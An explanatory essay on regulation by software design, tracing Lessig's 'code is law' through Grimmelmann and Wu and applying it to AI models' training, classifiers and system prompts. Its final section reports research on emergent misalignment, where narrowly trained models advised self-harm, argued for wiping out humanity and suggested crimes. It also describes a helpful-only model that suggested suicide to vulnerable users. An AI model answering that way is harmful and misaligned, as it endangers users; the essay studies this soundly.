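# Code as law: regulation by software design, from the early internet to AI models

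## The claim that software regulates as law does

"Code is law" is shorthand for the idea that the design of software and hardware regulates what people do in a digital system, much as legislation regulates what they do elsewhere. Lawrence Lessig, an American professor of constitutional law, made the phrase famous in his book *Code and Other Laws of Cyberspace* (1999). A company may want to keep strangers out of its files. A legislature can make it a crime to read them, and the courts can then punish anyone who does. An engineer can also put the files behind a password, which stops most strangers from reading them. Lessig argued that both measures regulate, and that lawyers had paid too little attention to the second. He was writing about the internet of the 1990s. The question of how design regulates behaviour arises again with AI models, because developers train a model's behaviour instead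 of writing it out line by line.

### The belief that governments could not regulate the internet

Lessig was answering a view common in the 1990s, that governments could not control the internet whatever laws they passed. Its best-known statement came from John Perry Barlow, a co-founder of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil-liberties group. In *A Declaration of the Independence of Cyberspace*, Barlow (1996) told governments that they had no sovereignty online and declared the new social space "naturally independent" of them. The text is dated 8 February 1996, the day President Clinton signed a telecommunications act that restricted indecent speech online. In his covering message, *A Cyberspace Independence Declaration* (1996), Barlow complained that the act set a penalty of $250,000 for using a common swear word on the internet. The Supreme Court struck down part of the act the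 following year.

David Johnson and David Post made the case in legal terms in *Law And Borders* (1996). States make law for territories, and a physical border warns travellers that the rules change when they cross it. Online, Johnson and Post argued, events are less closely tied to places, so laws based on geography become harder to apply and harder to justify. They argued that the screens and passwords separating the online world from the physical one form their own border, and that the space behind it could make its own rules rather than be lawless. Jack Goldsmith, a legal scholar on the other side of the debate, called people with such views "regulation skeptics", and noted in *Against Cyberanarchy* that they made both a descriptive claim about what territorial law can do online and a normative one.

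Lessig's reply concerned what law can do. He argued that the internet resisted regulation because of its design. In *On liberty in cyberspace*, Lessig explains that the internet's basic protocols, known as TCP/IP, pass data between networks without checking what the data are or who sent them. A government that cannot find out who did something, or where, will struggle to punish it. But engineers chose those protocols, and they can add others on top that identify users. In *The Law of the Horse*, Lessig (1999) wrote that "Cyberspace has no nature", meaning that many different designs could deliver what people use the internet for, and that some of them would make regulation easy. In *Code version 2.0*, the second edition of his book, Lessig (2006) uses the term "is-ism" for the mistake of treating the present design as the only possible one.

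He had seen two such designs at work. At the University of Chicago in the mid-1990s, anyone could plug a computer into a network socket and use the internet without giving a name. The provost, a scholar of free speech, had decided that the university should protect anonymous communication as much as the First Amendment requires the government to. At Harvard Law School, a machine could connect only after a member of the university had registered it, and the network then linked all activity to the machine it came from. Both universities gave access to the same internet, but an administrator could trace an act to its source much more easily at Harvard than at Chicago.

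Lessig called this a small claim, and it is, because the Harvard network shows only that a more controllable internet is possible, not that one will come. He predicted that commerce and government would add identification until cyberspace became the most regulable space people had ever known. In 2006 he conceded that some of his forecasts had not yet come true, but he kept the one about identity technologies, which friends had called a "whopper". The small claim is enough to answer Barlow, whose declaration depends on the word "naturally", but it only partly answers Johnson and Post. Even if engineers can redesign the network so that a state can enforce its law there, whether that state has any right to bind people who live elsewhere remains open. Lessig discussed the competing claims of states in a separate part of his book.

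### Four constraints on conduct

Lessig uses "regulation" for anything that constrains what a person does, and he sorts the constraints into law, social norms, markets and architecture. His first example is smoking. Laws ban the sale of cigarettes to minors and forbid smoking on aircraft. Under social norms, a smoker in a private car is expected to ask the other passengers before lighting up. The market constrains smoking through the price of cigarettes. The architecture is the way cigarettes are made, since nicotine makes it hard to stop and a strong smell limits where a person can smoke.

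The state imposes law by issuing commands and threatening to punish those who disobey. (Lessig admits that law also grants rights and sets up institutions, but he needs only this part of it.) A community enforces norms through criticism, stigma or exclusion, without any central authority. Sellers impose the constraint of the market by asking a price, though they rely on property and contract law to do so. Lessig uses "architecture" to mean the physical world as people find it, such as walls, distances and the weight of heavy objects, whether or not somebody made it that way. Architecture differs from the other three because it can constrain people without anyone enforcing it, as a wall does once it is built.

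The constraints also take effect at different times. Lessig gives the example of someone who wants to cool off in a neighbour's air-conditioned house while the neighbour is away for the weekend. Trespass law forbids this, but the courts can punish the intruder only after the break-in, and disapproval from the other neighbours also comes afterwards. A lock, however, impedes the person before they get in. The market also imposes its constraint in advance, since someone who decides to cool their own house instead must pay for an air conditioner before the shop will hand it over.

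That is how it looks to an observer, but the person concerned may feel all of these constraints in advance. Most people who know the law of trespass will drop the plan as soon as they think of the law. Lessig compares this to a child who burns a hand once and then keeps away from flames. Law and norms depend on some such learning, because punishments for offences nobody had heard of would deter no one. A lock doesn't depend on it, since it stops even a thief who doesn't know it is there.

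Architecture needs nobody to carry it out, so it also removes the people who might refuse. Lessig's example is launching nuclear missiles. Crews in the silos were to launch them on command, under threat of court-martial, but tests showed that this was unreliable because each man had to decide whether to obey. Wiring every missile to one button on the president's desk would solve the problem, but it would also remove a check that, Lessig suggests, people might have reason to value.

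Lessig counts three constraints in physical space, not four, in *The Constitution of Code*, but his claim does not depend on the number. The list is useful for comparing constraints. To stop the theft of car radios, a legislature could threaten thieves with life in prison, or manufacturers could build radios that work in only one car. Either measure might end the thefts, but the redesigned radio may well cost less, and it avoids a barbaric punishment for a minor crime. A government can also act on the other constraints, for instance by taxing cigarettes or making manufacturers change their products.

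### What counts as code

Online, the place of architecture is taken by what Lessig calls code, meaning the software and hardware that make cyberspace what it is. *The Law of the Horse* defines it more exactly as the rules and instructions embedded in that software and hardware. Code includes protocols such as TCP/IP as well as the browsers, email programs and operating systems that run above them. Lessig expected the most sophisticated regulation in this upper layer.

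In his examples, America Online (AOL), then a large internet provider, required a password, while people could post anonymously to Usenet discussion groups. Some sites kept traces that linked a transaction to the person who made it, often through cookies (small files that a browser stores), while elsewhere users could choose whether to leave such traces. Encryption, which let only the recipient read a message, was available on some systems but not others. In each case, the choices of the people who wrote the software determined what users could do. Users may not notice these choices. One type of AOL chat room admitted only 23 people. The limit was arbitrary and could as easily have been 230, but a visitor would probably take it for a technical necessity.

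Others had described this idea before Lessig. Joel Reidenberg, another American legal scholar, called it "lex informatica" in a 1998 article on how technology can set the rules of information policy. Grimmelmann (2005), in *Regulation by Software*, calls that article the most important precursor of Lessig's formulation, and Tien, in *Architectural Regulation and Social Norms*, cites the two writers side by side. Lessig also credits Reidenberg, and says that much of his own book develops an idea from William Mitchell, who had described code as the law of cyberspace in *City of Bits* (1995). In a public conversation with the journalist John Battelle, *Why Can’t We Regulate the Internet Like We Regulate Real Space?*, Lessig traced his interest to a discussion at Yale Law School in about 1996, but could no longer say who had first expressed the idea.

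### A law of the horse

Frank Easterbrook, an American judge, doubted that any of this called for a new field of law. As Lessig recalls, Easterbrook told specialists at a University of Chicago conference that a "law of cyberspace" made no more sense than a "law of the horse". The comparison came from a former dean of the law school there, who used to boast that it offered no such course. Contract law covers the sale of a lame horse, and tort law covers a horse's kick to a passer-by. A course on every case involving a horse would teach neither properly. Easterbrook held that students learn the law of a specialised field best by studying general rules, and that law schools should teach only subjects that "could illuminate the entire law".

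Lessig accepted that test. In the published introduction to *The Law of the Horse*, he calls the concern fair and says he is not defending the law of the horse. He claims that cyberspace, unlike horses, passes the test because anyone who studies how to regulate it learns something general: a legal command backed by a threat is one tool among several, it has limits, and a government can often achieve more by working on the other constraints. Which tool it should use then depends on values as well as on what works.

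Many of Lessig's own examples of regulation by design are physical, and a law professor could have drawn the same lesson from them without the internet. Napoleon III rebuilt Paris with wide boulevards, which made it harder for insurgents to barricade the streets. An airline whose Monday-morning passengers complained about waiting for their bags parked the planes farther from the baggage hall, so that the bags were there when the passengers arrived. Lessig argues that physical surroundings change so slowly and at such expense that people forget anyone could have chosen otherwise, whereas programmers can rewrite software, which makes the choice easier to see. This is a reason to study cyberspace for what it teaches about regulation, but it doesn't show that the internet needs its own law of contract or torts. On that narrower point, Easterbrook's advice still holds.

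### What the slogan does and does not claim

Lessig's slogan later gained a second meaning. A blockchain is a ledger that many computers maintain together, and people can store programs on it that move money automatically. Some blockchain users use "code is law" to mean that whatever such a program does binds everyone who took part, even if nobody intended the result.

As Grimmelmann explains it, Lessig's phrase "code is law" means that code regulates behavior as law does, but does so like architecture, by constraining what people can do. The claim is about what code causes, not whether people should accept the outcome. A login page, for example, keeps people out whether or not it should. Lessig grants that code and law differ in important ways. A restriction on pollution reflects a deliberate judgment by the society that imposes it, while a restriction in software may reflect no such judgment.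 He asks readers to set these differences aside for a while and see what they learn.

A story in the notes to his book shows how much the two meanings differ. The writer Julian Dibbell traded in the virtual goods of an online game, *Ultima Online*, and found that a seller was offering him a stolen weapon. He asked a more experienced trader what to do, and the man replied that the deal was fair because the designers had made thieving one of the game's skills. Dibbell bought the weapon, felt uneasy, and said later that he might not do it again. The software determined only what players could do, but the experienced trader treated it as also settling whether a decent person should profit from theft.

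Lessig concluded that if code governs people, the public has as much reason to question it as to question a statute. He wanted citizens to "interrogate the architecture of cyberspace as we interrogate the code of Congress".

### The parts of an AI service

A chatbot or other AI service is also code in Lessig's sense, since it sets conditions on what its users can do, but those conditions come from several different parts of the service. A language model is a program that responds to text with more text, produced a small piece at a time. Its weights are the numbers, often many billions, that determine how it responds. Training adjusts those weights, typically first on a very large body of text and then on examples or ratings of good answers. A system prompt is text that the service's operator gives the model before the user's message, such as an instruction to discuss only the operator's products.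 A safety classifier is a separate program that scores requests or answers and blocks those above a threshold. In a hosted release, the developer keeps control of the weights, and people can use the model only through an online service. In an open-weight release, the developer publishes the weights so others can run and alter the model on their own machines, often without access to the training data or code.

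## How regulation by software differs from law and from physical design

Lessig treated software as a kind of architecture, the online counterpart of a wall or a lock. James Grimmelmann, then a law student at Yale, agreed that software regulates but thought the comparison underestimated it. Builders work with expensive and clumsy materials, so even an ambitious street plan can steer people only broadly, whereas a programmer can write far more detailed conditions. Software is also easier to break. A hacker can make a program destroy itself, which nobody can do to a highway. Grimmelmann concluded that software is "neither law nor architecture" and proposed adding it to Lessig's list of constraints as a separate kind.

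### Automated, immediate and plastic

The argument rests on three features of software. It is automated, so once the programmer has finished, the program decides each case without anyone's help. Software resembles Lessig's walls and locks in this respect, whereas a court needs judges, lawyers and marshals, and a market needs buyers and sellers. Handling one more case also costs almost nothing. Grimmelmann estimated that a $1,000 computer could carry out perhaps a hundred million billion operations in a working life of three years.

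Software is also immediate, because it prevents an act instead of punishing it afterwards. Lessig had noticed this about locks, and Grimmelmann concluded that a program must therefore allow or block an act when someone attempts it, using the information available then and the conditions the programmer wrote earlier. A court, unlike a program, can hear evidence that came to light after the event and decide for the first time that a certain fact matters.

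Finally, software is plastic, meaning that programmers can make it do almost anything they can describe precisely. Grimmelmann's example is a virtual soda machine. The simplest version releases a can when the customer presses a button. Another could check the customer's history with virtual vending machines and sell only to people who have never hit or shaken one. A third could release its whole stock for a single virtual dime, but only during one five-minute period before dawn each month, and only if the customer presses the cola button three times within eight seconds. Each of these rules has the form "if X happens, then the result should be Y", and a programmer can turn any such rule into a program if it is precise enough.

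A legislature could write conditions this detailed, but people would have to apply them, so law is plastic but not automated or immediate. Physical design is usually automated and immediate but not plastic. Software has all three features, though it is plastic only for the people who write it. If a calculator program shows numbers in decimal notation, the user cannot easily switch to scientific notation unless the programmer has provided that option. Grimmelmann later wrote in *Anarchy, Status Updates, and Utopia* that "whoever controls the software makes the rules" on services such as Facebook and PayPal.

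### Rules and standards

Lawyers distinguish between rules and standards. A rule, such as a speed limit of 55 miles per hour, fixes the outcome of cases in advance. A standard, such as a duty to drive at a reasonable speed, leaves the outcome to someone's judgment in each case. Rules make decisions more consistent, but standards work better when lawmakers know too little to write good rules.

Grimmelmann argues that software can only apply rules. It is automated, so nobody is there to exercise judgment, and it is immediate, so nobody can plead for an exception before the decision takes effect. The programmer has already fixed the response to every possible input. Suppose a soda machine turns away a customer because she once shook another machine that had kept her money. Her reason counts only if the programmer anticipated it and wrote it into the program. If he later sympathises with her,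 he can change the program, but only for future cases.

Even precise legal rules leave some room for judgment, because somebody has to establish the facts. If a shopkeeper bans anyone who has ever shaken a vending machine, someone must still decide whether a customer who leaned on a machine has shaken it, and that person's sympathies may affect the answer. Legal theorists have long made this criticism of rules. Grimmelmann replies that it doesn't apply to software, which has no separate fact-finding step. A virtual soda machine's record either contains a shake or it doesn't, and the program that reads the record also decides the case. This is convincing for a virtual machine, where the shaking is itself an event in software, but less so for offline events, which a clerk or a sensor must first turn into data. The clerk may have to decide what counts as a shake.

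Adding detail to rules that people apply gives them more discretion, because long and complicated rules create ambiguities and unexpected conflicts between provisions. A program, by contrast, can contain more conditions than anyone could list and still produce a definite answer for every input. As a result, even its programmers may not understand the rule it applies. The programmers of Deep Blue, a chess-playing computer, could not explain its moves.

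Most people know less about the software's rules than the programmers do. They see that it allowed one action and blocked another, and they have to guess the general pattern. If several programmers wrote different parts of a system, it may also be hard to find out whose decision caused a particular result. Grimmelmann claims only that software can apply a rule without anyone explaining it, not that software always hides its rules.

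### Rules that people cannot ignore

People often settle their affairs without regard to the law. Grimmelmann takes an example from the legal scholar Robert Ellickson. Whaling crews had at least three customs for deciding which ship owned a whale, and their choice depended on the species, the local geography and the hunting equipment. If both crews were content, they could follow these customs whatever the legal rule was, because a court hears a dispute only when someone brings it there.

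Software can directly control anything that exists only in software, such as domain names and items in online games. It is as if the law could physically move each whale to the ship that harpooned it first, and crews who followed a different custom then had to hand the whale over every time. People who dislike what the software does can at best reverse it, which takes time and effort. The programmer may never learn that a rule is causing trouble. Sellers find out when they have set the wrong price, and judges hear from the people in front of them, but a program keeps applying its rule whether or not the rule suits anyone.

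Grimmelmann also warns that the same three features make software prone to sudden failure. Because software is plastic, a hacker who replaces a program gains all the control that the original programmer had. Very small mistakes can let a hacker in. In the programming language C, one equals sign sets a value and two test whether values are equal, and programmers have created security holes in operating systems by typing one where they needed two. Software's immediacy also helps attackers, who can find out at once whether a password is right and have a computer try millions more. A legal loophole can take years to test, and a judge may close it even if the wording of the law allows it. Because software is automated, a fault can do a lot of damage before anyone notices it.

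### Online markets and digital rights management

These consequences are not always drawbacks. Grimmelmann used them to judge where software would regulate well, and he compared two cases.

Online markets, such as eBay auctions and the NASDAQ stock exchange, were the more successful example. Buyers and sellers want to know exactly when an offer becomes a deal, so rigid rules suit them. They need to see the terms, but not the other party's motives. They could also settle some matters themselves. For example, eBay gave the buyer and seller each other's email addresses at the end of an auction and let them arrange the shipping. A crash did little lasting harm because the goods were not in the computer. After an outage of two hours or more, eBay extended the affected auctions by 24 hours. Fees were low enough that most people had little to gain by dealing outside the system.

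Digital rights management (DRM) is software that lets customers use a digital work while preventing them from copying it freely. A typical online music store in 2005 sent its customers encrypted songs that only its own program could play, and that program would not release an unencrypted copy. These restrictions were rules, but American copyright law leaves some copying to a standard called fair use. Courts weigh several factors to decide whether a particular use was lawful without the owner's permission. Critics of DRM argued that no program could make that judgment. Grimmelmann did not find this decisive, because other lawyers found fair use so unpredictable that they would have preferred a clear rule.

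The other consequences troubled him more. Customers ran into restrictions they had no reason to expect. One electronic edition of the US Constitution did not allow printing, and some iTunes customers' songs stopped playing after they moved abroad. Copyright law did not forbid them to take their music with them, and a court would not have stopped them, but the software could not make an exception.

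DRM also gives its users a reason to defeat it. Someone who finds a single hole can extract an unprotected copy and give it to others, who then never need the DRM software. The program a Norwegian teenager used to break DVD protection was simple enough for someone to turn into a song. Grimmelmann doubted that any DRM system had survived a serious attack. Congress had already passed the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, which penalises people who make or distribute tools for getting around such systems. Grimmelmann took this as an admission that the software could not protect works on its own.

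In an online discussion of Grimmelmann's article, one reader suggested that the difference between music DRM and eBay had more to do with how much money was at stake. A song is worth so little that nobody would spend time negotiating an exception to its restrictions, and few people would use eBay's procedures to reverse a $5 sale. This helps explain why customers put up with DRM, and it also suggests why breaking it appeals to them, since one tool can unlock a whole music collection.

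The experts' success in breaking DRM shows that it could not reliably stop copying, but whether DRM failed also depends on what it was for. According to Samuelson (2003), in *DRM {and, or, vs.} the Law*, its main purpose was to change what consumers thought they were entitled to do with digital content, rather than to prevent infringement. If so, a system that experts had broken could still succeed with customers who never tried to get around it and came to regard its limits as normal.

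### Whether a calculator regulates, and whether anyone must intend it

Grimmelmann says that a calculator program regulates calculation as well as enabling it, because it offers certain actions and excludes all others, including writing a letter. This seems to stretch the word "regulate". The legal scholar Orin Kerr made a similar complaint about Lessig's slogan in *Code Is Law, Or Is It?*, a post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy. If anything that shapes behaviour is law, he wrote, then "physics is law, chemistry is law, fear is law", and so is human eyesight. Dan Simon and others who discussed Grimmelmann's article online raised the examples of toothpicks and squeaky tennis shoes. They accepted that a shoe's design constrains its wearer, but saw no use in calling that regulation.

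The differences between software and shoes don't fully answer this. One commenter pointed out that exposing a hidden constraint is worthwhile only if the constraint matters once people can see it, which seems right. Calling a program a regulator doesn't show that the public has reason to care about it, so a critic still has to explain what people lose.

A narrower definition might count only intended constraints. This would exclude the effects of the weather, but also many constraints imposed by software. Grimmelmann observes that almost every program makes some decisions that its creator neither expected nor intended. A bug can lock a customer out of her bank account just as firmly as a deliberate block would.

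It is also hard to tell from the outside whether a limit is deliberate. In 2005 most streaming media players gave users no way to save a recording to their hard drive. Grimmelmann notes that the designers had left the function out deliberately, usually to serve copyright holders, but a user could easily take this for the same kind of limit as a calculator's inability to handle text. Physical design can hide a decision in the same way. Grimmelmann borrows Lee Tien's example of phone booth doors, which strengthen a caller's claim to privacy under the Fourth Amendment, the provision that restricts government searches. If the government required booths without doors, few people would think of it as a rule about privacy.

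Lessig's definition does not require intention, since he counts distances and the weight of heavy objects as architecture. But to decide which constraints deserve public attention, a reader can ask whether somebody can change them. Grimmelmann suggests this test by comparing software with the laws of nature. People can ignore neither, but the burdens that software imposes result from a decision "over which someone has control". A programmer can fix the bug at the bank, for example, or add a way to save recordings. By this test the calculator regulates too, but its constraint hardly matters because anyone who wants to write a letter can open another program. It would matter more on a device that could run nothing else. The designer's intention mainly affects blame. A company that conceals a restriction is more to blame than one that overlooked a bug, even if both harm users equally.

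### Using code to escape the law

Software can constrain people, but people also use it to escape constraints, as Tim Wu, then a law professor at the University of Virginia, pointed out in *When Code Isn't Law* (2003). He thought "code is law" could not explain why so many people had stopped obeying some laws, such as copyright, while still obeying most others. He compared the programmer to a tax lawyer, who does not rewrite the law but looks for gaps between its goals and its actual reach. A casino, for example, can move its servers overseas, outside the territory where a gambling ban applies.

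Wu used a simple model to explain who takes this route. People will pay for a way around a law when:

expected benefit > expected punishment that remains + cost of the way around it

Wu concludes that large, scattered groups tend to avoid laws they dislike, whereas organised groups lobby to change them. Suppose a driver gains $50 by driving at 80 miles per hour where the limit is 55. The fine is $500 and the chance of being caught is 20 percent, so the expected punishment is $100 and the driver obeys. A $40 radar detector that removed any chance of being caught would make speeding worthwhile. Drivers could instead campaign to repeal the limit. A $100,000 campaign split among 100,000 drivers would cost each of them only $1 for a benefit of $50. But drivers are not organised, and each would prefer to let the others pay. A program can help a scattered group avoid a law, as the radar detector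 helps the driver.

Wu's main example was file sharing. Copyright owners had seldom pursued people who made copies at home. They relied instead on controlling the few businesses that could copy and distribute works on a large scale, such as publishers and record manufacturers, which Wu calls gatekeepers. Napster, which appeared in June 1999, let people copy songs from one another's hard drives, so no central seller held the music. But its searches went through a central server, which gave the record companies a target, and they sued in December. The early version of Gnutella, a later program, had no central server. This made it harder for copyright owners to sue, but it also made the network harder to run, since searches could overload it and copyright owners could fill it with fake files.

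The programs also took advantage of what people thought was acceptable. In a 1989 survey by a congressional research office, 63 percent of consumers accepted taping music for a friend, while 76 percent objected to selling copies. File sharing looked like taping for a friend, although it could happen on an enormous scale. Wu did not expect the method to work against most laws, because few others depended as heavily on gatekeepers as copyright law did or had as little public support. File sharers also relied on other people to keep paying for music.

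Much of Wu's argument fits Lessig's account. Wu accepts that code works by shaping what people can do. File-sharing programs do this as much as DRM does, though they benefit different people. Lessig never said that code must serve lawmakers. He also held that governments can respond by influencing how technology is designed, and some tried. In 2002, Congressman Howard Berman proposed a bill to protect copyright owners from liability if they disrupted file-sharing networks. *Code is Law?* (Filby, 2013) describes Western legislatures as increasingly relying on code to detect infringement, identify the people responsible and enforce the law.

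Wu's example is harder to reconcile with Lessig's prediction that cyberspace would become the most regulable space people had known. The recording industry issued thousands of subpoenas from the spring of 2003, yet *P2P and the Future of Private Copying* (2005) reports that people were still trading billions of music files every month. Lessig's framework describes the tools available to a regulator, but it also needs to include those available to everyone else, because a few programmers could give millions of people a way around copyright law.

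## How trained behaviour differs from coded rules

Grimmelmann argued that software can only apply rules, because a programmer fixes the response to every input before anyone uses the program. Nobody fixes a language model's responses this way, because the responses depend on weights learned in training. A developer that wants the model to follow a norm, such as "give no individual dosing advice", therefore has to create a trained disposition, a tendency to respond in a certain way.

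### How a norm becomes a disposition

Developers begin with pretraining, in which the model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in a passage of text. A training program then adjusts the model's weights slightly to make the token that actually follows more probable, and repeats this across an enormous collection of text. Pretraining contains no norm about dosing. The collection probably includes package leaflets, pharmacists' advice and forum posts by people who have misread the leaflet, and the model learns to continue all of them plausibly.

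*An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) describes the two stages that typically follow, training on example answers and then training on preferences. In the first, called supervised fine-tuning, the developer supplies conversations that show how the model should respond. In one of them, a parent might ask how much ibuprofen to give a child who weighs 20 kilos, and the answer might explain what the medicine does and refer the parent to a pharmacist for the dose. The training program adjusts the weights much as it did in pretraining, but now to make the tokens of the example answer more probable.

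In preference training, people compare two answers that the model has produced and choose the better one, so the model does not need a perfect answer to copy. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the developer uses these choices to train a second model, called a reward model, which scores new answers. The training program then adjusts the first model so that its answers score higher. Another method, direct preference optimisation, trains the model directly on the choices, without a separate reward model. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) points out that a reward conveys much less than an example does, since it is only a single number. It shows that one answer about ibuprofen did better than another, but not whether the raters objected to the dose, the tone or the length.

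Developers can also train a model against a model specification, a written statement of how it should behave. Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026) explain in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* that people and other AI models evaluate a model's answers against specifications, which the developer typically writes. A grader can mark down any answer that gives an individual dose, and the training program adjusts the weights accordingly. Some systems can also look up the specification and reason about it before they answer.

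No one ever writes an instruction about ibuprofen that the machine will execute. The norm influences the examples and the grades, and these change the weights, which make some answers more likely. Similar steps can produce the opposite disposition. For internal evaluations, OpenAI made a "helpful-only" version of GPT-4o by removing safety-related questions and refusals from the examples and rewarding the model for answering every query. Wang and colleagues found that this version also suggested suicide to vulnerable users unprompted. OpenAI had not known about this behaviour, and the researchers thought it was probably a side effect of the helpful-only training.

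### What the service adds at run time

Users reach a hosted model through further layers, which the developer or operator can change without altering the weights. The table shows what these layers might be in an invented health chatbot.

| Layer | Example | What determines the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Account rules | Only registered adults can ask about prescription medicines | A written condition |
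| Tool permissions | The model can search a database of leaflets but cannot issue a prescription | A written condition |
| Safety classifier | The service blocks requests that score above 0.8 for dosing advice | A trained score and a written threshold |
| System prompt | "Discuss only medicines that our pharmacy sells" | The model's trained response to that text |
| Weights | The model tends to decline questions about individual doses | Training |

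Account rules and tool permissions are code in Lessig's sense, like AOL's password or its limit of 23 people in a chat room. A language model produces only text, so it cannot issue a prescription by itself. It can produce a request to do so, which an ordinary program carries out or ignores. If the operator has not given permission, clever wording from the user will not get a prescription issued unless the program has a security hole.

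A system prompt resembles code in that the operator writes it and can change it in a minute. But it is part of the text that the model responds to, along with the user's message, rather than a set of instructions that the machine executes. How closely the answer follows the prompt depends on training. A safety classifier combines coded rules with trained behaviour, since a programmer sets the threshold but the score comes from training.

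Whether the weights are code depends on which of Lessig's definitions one uses. They meet his broad definition because they are part of the software and set conditions on what users can do. A parent who asks the chatbot for a dose and doesn't get one is constrained, whatever the cause. Lessig's narrower definition, in *The Law of the Horse*, refers to rules and instructions embedded in the software. The weights don't fit this definition because they contain no instruction about doses that a programmer could point to.

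### One norm in three forms

Suppose the health chatbot may explain what a medicine does and what its leaflet contains, but may not tell a particular person how much to take. The operator could block every request that contains "dose", "dosage" or "how many tablets". A programmer can write this rule in a few minutes, and anyone who reads it can tell what it will block. But it would block a student's question about how researchers chose the dose in a vaccine trial, which the norm allows, and let through "Can my daughter have two of these?", which the norm forbids.

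The operator could instead train a safety classifier on requests that people have labelled as allowed or barred. A classifier can recognise the question about the daughter even though it contains none of the keywords, but it makes errors of its own. In an invented example, 50 of 1,000 requests ask for individual dosing advice. The classifier detects 90 percent of these, so it stops 45 and misses 5. It also wrongly blocks 2 percent of the other 950, or 19 requests, so about 30 percent of the 64 blocked requests broke no rule. Lowering the threshold for blocking would catch some of the five it missed, but would also block more allowed requests. The share of blocks that are wrong also depends on how common barred requests are. If only 5 of the 1,000 were barred, the same classifier would stop four or five of them and wrongly block about 20 others.

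With a trained disposition, the model itself declines to give the dose. Unlike a block, it can explain the leaflet and leave out only the calculation for the daughter. It may also respond differently to a nurse who asks what the leaflet recommends for a child of that weight. But it may over-refuse by declining to explain the leaflet at all, or give the dose to someone who asks for it as part of a story. As with the classifier, somebody has to send requests and count these failures, because the developer cannot find out how often they happen by reading the norm or the training examples.

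### Chance and judgment

A keyword rule gives the same result every time it is applied to the same message. A classifier normally does too, because it computes the same score for the same text. The 90 percent is its record across many requests, and resending a blocked request will not normally get it through. A language model computes a probability for each possible next token, and the service usually picks among the likelier ones at random. The model can therefore refuse to give a dose the first time it is asked and give one when it is asked the same question again.

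In *Algorithmic Authority & the Clinical Standard of Care*, Aiersilan (2026) counts this randomness among the limits of applying "code is law" to AI systems that suggest diagnoses. He argues that the choice of training data, the mathematical goal of training and the design of the screen all steer a doctor's attention, and so regulate medicine in practice. He adds that AI systems update their own parameters over time, but an ordinary chatbot's weights stay the same until the developer replaces them.

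An operator can remove most of the randomness by always taking the most probable token, but trivial changes to the question may still alter the answer. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) took models they had deliberately trained on harmful examples and added one or a few random tokens to the end of eight test questions. They made 200 versions of the questions and averaged the harmfulness of 30 answers to each. In the four models they report, the scores for versions of the same question were spread over 52 to 74 points on average, on a 100-point scale. Ordinary models may well be steadier, but a programmer wouldn't expect a keyword rule to change its result because of a stray token that wasn't on its list.

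Grimmelmann's claim that software cannot apply standards also needs revising. His soda machine could not respond to a reason its programmer had not anticipated, but a language model may change its answer when a user gives it such a reason. A developer can also train a model on a norm as vague as "be careful with medical questions", and the model will produce some response to every medical question, including those no training example covered.

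This is like applying a standard, except that a court can check whether someone who claims to be a nurse is one, while the model usually has only the user's word. Kolt and colleagues, who want AI systems to borrow methods of legal interpretation, also concede that today's systems cannot yet make the complex moral judgments that some of those methods require. By a rule, lawyers mean that someone decided the cases in advance, and nobody did that for the model. For the people who write the norm and those who live under it, the model therefore behaves more like an official with a vague instruction than like a password. The weights could still be called a rule in the sense that the same weights, input and random numbers will normally give the same output. In that sense a model resembles Deep Blue, whose programmers could not explain its moves.

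### Narrow training, broad changes

A keyword list covers only the cases on it. The main advantage of a trained disposition is that it extends to cases nobody listed, but the developer does not choose how far, and researchers have found that it can extend much too far.

The best-known evidence concerns "emergent misalignment", in which training on a narrow task makes a model's behaviour worse on unrelated ones. Jan Betley and colleagues discovered it by training models on 6,000 ordinary programming requests, each paired with code that contained a security flaw. None of the examples mentioned the flaw or stated a harmful purpose. The researchers then asked the models questions unrelated to programming. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (Drake and Eberstadt, 2026) gives the resulting rates of misaligned answers as roughly 20 percent for GPT-4o and 50 percent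 for the later GPT-4.1. Some answers advised users to electrocute themselves or argued for wiping out humanity, according to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026). Models trained the same way on secure code did not show the effect.

Wang and colleagues at OpenAI reproduced this on GPT-4o and then tried other subjects, including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance. For each subject, they had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. Every set of wrong answers produced broad misalignment, and none of the correct sets did. When asked for ways to make money quickly, a model trained on bad car maintenance advice suggested bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones. When the researchers mixed good and bad data, misalignment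 appeared once bad answers made up 25 percent of the health data or 75 percent of the code data. Rewarding wrong answers had a similar effect to training on examples of them.

Other researchers have since found it in more models. Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, had GPT-4o rate how well aligned answers were on a scale from 0 to 100. Training on insecure code reduced GPT-4.1's average from 93.3 to 41.9, while secure code left it at 93.6. The averages of GPT-4o and two of Alibaba's Qwen models also fell, by 25 to 36 points. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), training on risky financial advice raised the share of misaligned answers from Llama-3.3-70B, an open-weight model, from 0 to 40.7 percent.

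The effect varies widely in size and sometimes almost disappears. When Drake and Eberstadt trained a Qwen model on the insecure code, 3.4 percent of its answers were misaligned after low-rank adaptation, which trains a small set of added weights, but only 0.3 percent were after training that adjusted all the weights. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes six small models trained on a mix of harmful data and ordinary chat data. Only one of them became noticeably misaligned, at 18 percent. When Li and colleagues kept the content of the training data but changed its format, for example by rewriting bad medical advice as computer functions, the rate of misalignment fell by 52.5 percent on average. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) describes the misalignment as broad but uneven across questions. Narrow training can clearly have broad effects, but these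 results do not support a general estimate of how likely those effects are.

Researchers disagree about the cause. Wang and colleagues compared the models' internal activity before and after the harmful training. One pattern that had become stronger was also active on quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text. Strengthening this "toxic persona" in the original GPT-4o produced malicious answers, and weakening it in a misaligned model made them rarer. The researchers suggest that a model learns many kinds of character in pretraining, and that training on bad advice strengthens the characters who would give it. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) searched a million web documents from a pretraining collection for the source of similar patterns, and retrieved stories about villains and domination.

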